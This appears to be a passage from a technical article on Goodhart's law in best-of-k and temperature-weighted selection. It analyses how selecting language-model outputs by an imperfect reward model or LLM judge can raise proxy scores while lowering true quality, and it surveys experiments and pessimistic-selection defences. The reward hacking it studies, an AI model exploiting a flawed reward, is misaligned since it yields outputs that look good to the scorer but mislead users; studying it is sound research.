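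In the simplest form of Goodhart's law, called *regressional*, the reward equals the true score plus independent noise. Picking the output with the highest reward therefore favors outputs with high noise as well as high true scores. If the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, on average only half of the gain in reward from selection is a gain in true score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the reward overstates the true gain. In this case, the overstatement is 0.77 standard deviations of the reward with 10 candidates and 1.25 with 100.

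But regressional noise of this kind cannot produce a peak, because half of a rising score still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the *extremal* form, in which strong selection picks answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. A reward model might learn that longer answers are better, then give high scores to answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

### A regression model of selection

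*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) calculates the effect of selection in linear regression. The model learns from true labels by Bayesian regression with a normal prior on the coefficients. For a new input $x$, it produces a normal distribution of possible answers with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. The mean is a ridge prediction, with $\lambda$ equal to the noise variance divided by the product of $n$ and the prior variance of each coefficient. The variance $s^2$ combines the label noise with the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients. The theory assumes that there are more examples than features and that label noise is low enough for the fit to vary little between training samples.

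Let $y_T = x^\top\beta_T$ be the true answer and $y_P = x^\top\beta_P$ the answer with the highest reward. The reward for an answer $y$ is $-(y-y_P)^2$. The procedure draws $k$ answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{reward}/\tau}$. The *temperature* $\tau$ sets how strict the choice is. Near zero, the procedure always picks the highest reward, which is best-of-k selection, and at very high temperatures it ignores the reward. The expected error on the true target is

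$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i=1}^k (y_i-y_T)^2\,e^{-(y_i-y_P)^2/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^k e^{-(y_j-y_P)^2/\tau}}\right].$$

### From one answer to unlimited answers

Take a temperature near zero. With one answer there is nothing to choose, so the error is $(m-y_T)^2+s^2$, the model's own squared error plus its sampling variance. With unlimited answers, some answer lies arbitrarily close to $y_P$, and the error is $(y_P-y_T)^2$. Averaged over inputs, the two ends are

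$$\|\hat\beta-\beta_T\|_\Sigma^2 + s^2 \quad\text{for } k=1, \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\Sigma^2 \quad\text{for unlimited } k .$$

The second is again the misalignment floor. At that point, selection has replaced the model's error with the reward's, so training the model on more data doesn't reduce the error. If the floor is higher than the error of a single answer, unlimited selection gives a larger error than no selection.

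The table covers the cases in between, for a model that is right on average ($m = y_T$) and has $s^2 = 1$. Each column uses a different distance between $y_P$ and $y_T$.

| Answers sampled (k) | Error, reward correct | Error, reward off by 0.5 | Error, reward off by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 1.83 |
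| 100 | 0.0003 | 0.25 | 2.24 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

In the last column, a second answer reduces the error slightly, and each further answer increases it. When the model is right on average, the error falls with every extra answer exactly when $(y_P-y_T)^2$ is at most $s^2/2$. Above that threshold, the error is lowest at a finite $k$. The reward's mistake varies from input to input, and inputs with large mistakes cause most of the increase in error. For normally distributed features, the average error is therefore lowest at a finite $k$ whenever the floor exceeds $s^2/4$.

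If the model is wrong on average, the direction of the reward's mistake matters too. Halder and Pehlevan's formula for large $k$ implies that the error dips below its final value, and so has a best finite $k$, when

$$(y_P-y_T)(y_P-m) > \frac{s^2}{2} .$$

The left side is negative when $y_P$ lies between the model's mean and the truth. Such a reward is wrong but still moves the answers in the right direction. The left side is large and positive when $y_P$ is far from the truth and outside that interval, on either side.

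These gains are relative to a single random answer, which is a weak baseline in regression. Averaging the $k$ answers requires no reward and gives an error of $(m-y_T)^2+s^2/k$. In the table's example, averaging ten answers gives an error of 0.10, lower than the error from selecting among ten with a reward that is off by 0.5. But written proofs can't be averaged, so selection matters more for language models than it does here.

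### What the temperature does

At high temperatures, the error formula simplifies to a series that separates the benefit of selection from its harm. Write $u = 2s^2/\tau$, which is small when the temperature is high. The error is then

$$(m-y_T)^2+s^2 \;-\; u\left(1-\frac1k\right)C_1 \;+\; u^2\left(1-\frac1k\right)\left(1-\frac2k\right)C_2 \;-\;\cdots$$

$$C_1 = s^2+2(m-y_T)(m-y_P), \qquad C_2 = C_1+(m-y_P)^2 .$$

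The term with $C_1$ comes from the covariance between reward and error among the model's own answers. If answers with higher rewards tend to have lower errors, $C_1$ is positive and mild selection helps. This is always true when the truth and $y_P$ lie on the same side of the model's mean. Halder and Pehlevan show that the same covariance gives the first correction for any model, reward and measure of error.

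The term with $C_2$ usually works against selection, and it depends on $k$ differently. Two answers already provide half of the maximum benefit from the first term, while the factor $(1-1/k)(1-2/k)$ is still zero. At ten answers, the benefit has reached 90 percent of its maximum and the harm 72 percent. A badly placed reward makes $C_2$ much larger than $C_1$, so the harm eventually outweighs the benefit. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of answers,

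$$k \approx \frac{4\,C_2}{3\,C_2-C_1/u} ,$$

when both coefficients and the denominator are positive. A higher temperature reduces the denominator and raises the best $k$. Once the denominator reaches zero, more answers always help.

With unlimited answers, the selected answer at any temperature is exactly normally distributed, with mean $(1-w)m+w\,y_P$ and variance $(1-w)s^2$, where $w = 2s^2/(2s^2+\tau)$. The temperature therefore sets how far the answer moves from the model's mean toward $y_P$. If the model is right on average and the reward is off by more than $s/\sqrt2$, the best temperature is $4(y_P-y_T)^2-2s^2$. For the reward that is off by 1.5, the best temperature is 7, which lowers the error from 2.25 to 0.89.

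Choosing that temperature requires knowing how wrong the reward is. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this kind of soft selection on models that control robots, with 75 candidates per choice. No single temperature was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper describes the benefit as modest.

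### The best reward is usually not the truth

One might expect the true coefficients to make the best reward. But at any temperature above zero, the selected answer is still partly the model's own, so it keeps part of the model's error. With unlimited answers, the reward that cancels this error has its maximum at

$$y_P = y_T+\frac{\tau}{2s^2}\,(y_T-m) .$$

The best reward overshoots the truth in the direction opposite to the model's error, much as the best teacher's labels differ from the true ones to compensate for the student's shrinkage. For $k$ answers, Halder and Pehlevan find that this shift is multiplied by approximately $k/(k-2)$.

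For example, suppose a ridge fit keeps 90 percent of every true coefficient and the temperature is $10s^2$. The best reward then has coefficients 1.5 times as large as the true ones. The selected answer is five-sixths the model's mean and one-sixth the reward's maximum, so its coefficients are $\tfrac56(0.9)+\tfrac16(1.5)=1$ times the true ones. Designing such a reward requires knowing the model's error. The correction also disappears as the temperature goes to zero, where the best reward for unlimited answers has the true coefficients.

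### How fast a perfect reward helps

With a perfect reward and a temperature near zero, the error for large $k$ is

$$\frac{\pi s^2}{k^2}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{(m-y_T)^2}{s^2}\right).$$

Near the truth, $k$ random answers lie at distances of roughly $1/k$ from one another, so the closest one has an error proportional to $1/k$ and a squared error proportional to $1/k^2$. The exponential factor reflects how rarely the model produces answers near the truth. If the model's mean is off by $2s$, reaching a given error takes 7.4 times as many answers as with a correct mean. If it is off by $3s$, it takes 90 times as many.

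The rate at which the error falls with the number of answers $k$ depends on how the answers are distributed. If their density at distance $r$ from the truth is proportional to $r^\nu$, the error falls as $k^{-2/(1+\nu)}$. Doubling $k$ therefore divides the error by four at $\nu=0$ but only halves it at $\nu=1$.

Halder and Pehlevan use these formulas to compare using computation to increase $k$ with using it to train on more data. When the model is already nearly right and the reward is perfect, doubling $k$ divides the error by four, while doubling the training data barely changes it. This advantage shrinks as the labels get noisier, and it depends on the reward being perfect because otherwise the error stops falling at the floor.

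### Tests on language models

Halder and Pehlevan looked for the same patterns on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems. They sampled answers from six language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. For the reward, they used two kinds of judge. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is trained to check each step of a solution, while Mistral-7B-Instruct is a general chat model that they asked for a score from 0 to 10.

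With the step-checking judge, Llama's accuracy rose from 77 to 87 percent. At a temperature of zero, the error fell almost steadily as the number of answers grew, roughly as a power of $k$ but more slowly than $1/k^2$. With the chat model as judge, accuracy rose by only 1 percent and peaked at a finite number of answers and a temperature above zero. A more detailed prompt made this judge more reliable and lowered the best temperature, as the theory predicts for a better reward.

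The chat model's scores could be erratic. In one example, a solution contained an arithmetic slip, $9\times2=20$, but ended with the correct answer, 18. The judge gave it 0, the lowest possible score, with the short prompt and 5 with the detailed one, even though the experiment counts an answer as correct if its final number is right.

The experimental curves have the shape the theory predicts. The experiments do not test the theory's formulas, because an answer to a word problem is either right or wrong and nobody measured anything like $y_P$ or $\delta$ for the judges.

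### Why average error understates the harm

When a model is fitted to a proxy, the floor is an average over ordinary inputs, so a mistake that affects 2 percent of cases has a weight of 2 percent. Selecting outputs by reward gives more weight to answers that the reward overrates, and the chance of picking one rises with the number of answers to choose from.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The figures for best-of-k selection below follow from its numbers.

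| Answer | Probability | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare and bad | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Reward and quality have a correlation of 0.88 across the model's answers, and the rare answer accounts for only about 2 percent of the reward's average absolute error. But best-of-k picks that answer whenever it appears. The expected quality is 0.74 with one answer, peaks at 0.84 with four and falls to 0.58 with 50. With 19 or more answers, best-of-k gives lower expected quality than taking the first answer.

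The same thing can happen when an optimiser chooses an action instead of a text. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an accurate, stable and calibrated predictive model fitted to randomised data. The treatment with the best predicted outcome still has a true outcome of zero, because the optimiser picks it from a region where data are sparse and the prediction is wrong.

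The outcome at large $k$ therefore depends on the extremes of the distributions. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) compares the highest rewards among correct answers with the highest among incorrect ones. If both sets of rewards are normally distributed and the incorrect answers' rewards vary more, an incorrect answer eventually has the highest reward as $k$ grows, even if correct answers have higher rewards on average. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a similar result for a proxy that equals the goal plus an error. Selection remains useful if extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error. As extreme errors become more common, selection first becomes useless and then harmful.

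*Tail Competition* also proposes a way to estimate, from the rewards alone, the risk of sampling too many answers. But in the three-answer example, the rewards would be the same if the rare answer were excellent, and then sampling more would be the right choice.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculate how much the top of the range matters when developers train a model to maximise a reward, with a penalty of strength $b$ for moving away from the original model. The trained model produces each answer with its original probability multiplied by $e^{\text{reward}/b}$, which is also what selection at temperature $b$ does with unlimited answers. If true quality and reward are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected true quality is

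$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(r)\,e^{r/b}\,dr}{\int_0^1 e^{r/b}\,dr} ,$$

where $q(r)$ is the true quality of answers with reward $r$. At $b=0.1$, the tenth of answers with the highest rewards receives 63 percent of the weight, and the lower half receives less than 1 percent. A reward that ranks only the best tenth of answers correctly can therefore do nearly as well as a perfect one. The formula assumes that answers of equal quality always receive equal rewards, so it excludes rewards that also respond to something irrelevant, such as length.

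Zhang and colleagues used lists of yes-or-no criteria, written by GPT-4.1, as the reward. The initial lists agreed with GPT-4.1's direct judgement on 66 percent of comparisons between weaker answers, but on only 40 percent between stronger ones, with ties counted as errors. They then had GPT-4.1 refine the criteria by asking it what distinguished pairs of very good answers from several models. Agreement rose to 70 percent on the weaker answers and 48 percent on the stronger ones. On health questions, a model trained with the refined lists beat a fixed competitor 34 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for one trained with the initial lists. GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged these contests, but the score on a separate medical benchmark also rose, from 0.30 to 0.35.

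### Pessimistic selection

Another approach is to keep the reward model unchanged but trust it less on unusual answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network on typical answers to reproduce the reward model's internal features. When the small network's error on an answer is large, the answer is probably unlike the typical ones, so they subtract a larger penalty from its reward.

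Their theory uses a linear reward that is correct in a few familiar directions and arbitrary in the rest, while true quality depends only on the familiar ones. Best-of-$k$ selection, which picks the highest-reward answer out of $k$, achieves a fixed fraction of the possible gain, equal to the correlation between reward and true quality. If the irrelevant part of the reward varies as much as the relevant part, this fraction is 71 percent. In that case, the shortfall from the possible gain grows from 0.42 standard deviations of true quality with 8 answers to 0.89 with 512. For pessimistic selection, Yu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the shortfall that does not grow with $k$.

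This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because best-of-k reaches the limit on losses only when it chooses among many answers. With one unfamiliar direction and a network that measures unfamiliarity perfectly, the limit is 0.80 standard deviations, and best-of-k loses that much only with about 200 or more answers. With 100 unfamiliar directions of equal variance, the limit is at least 8 standard deviations, and best-of-k would lose that much only with more than $10^{150}$ answers. The theory also doesn't explain a fall in quality, because true quality keeps rising under best-of-k selection, only more slowly than it could.

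The experiments do show a fall in accuracy. Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test set | Reward alone, best k | Reward alone, k = 512 | Reward and penalty, k = 512 | Penalty alone, k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
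| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, combining the reward with the penalty avoids most of the decline and outperforms the reward alone, even at the reward's best $k$. On the two harder sets, the penalty works better without the reward, which suggests that the reward was mostly misleading and that typical answers were more often right. In one GSM8K example, the reward ranked a long, incorrect answer first out of 1,000, and adding the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also ignored the required format, so some of the improvement may come from favouring answers in the usual format.

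A penalty for unfamiliarity treats unusually good answers the same way as unusually bad ones. It helps when the model's typical answers are good, but when the model rarely gives the best answer, the penalty makes that answer less likely to be selected. A developer has to check some of the selected answers against the true target to find out which case applies.
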